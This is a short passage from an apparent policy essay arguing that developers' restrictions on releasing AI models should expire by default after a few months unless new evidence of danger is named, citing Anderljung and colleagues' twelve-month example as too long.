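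A time limit answers the objection best because it forces the developer to find evidence or end the restriction. Anderljung and colleagues give twelve months as an example, but that now looks too long for many models. Open-weight models catch up at hacking in well under a year, so attackers might be able to download an equivalent before the restriction ended. A limit of a few months, with a review whenever someone finds a much better way to use the model, would fit the current pace better.

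A restriction that ends by default also doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden dangers. Tests can rarely show that an ability is absent, so a developer that had to prove this could never release anything. If it instead has to name new evidence each time it extends a restriction, it can still respond to a real danger, but it can't withhold a model indefinitely just because the model is new.
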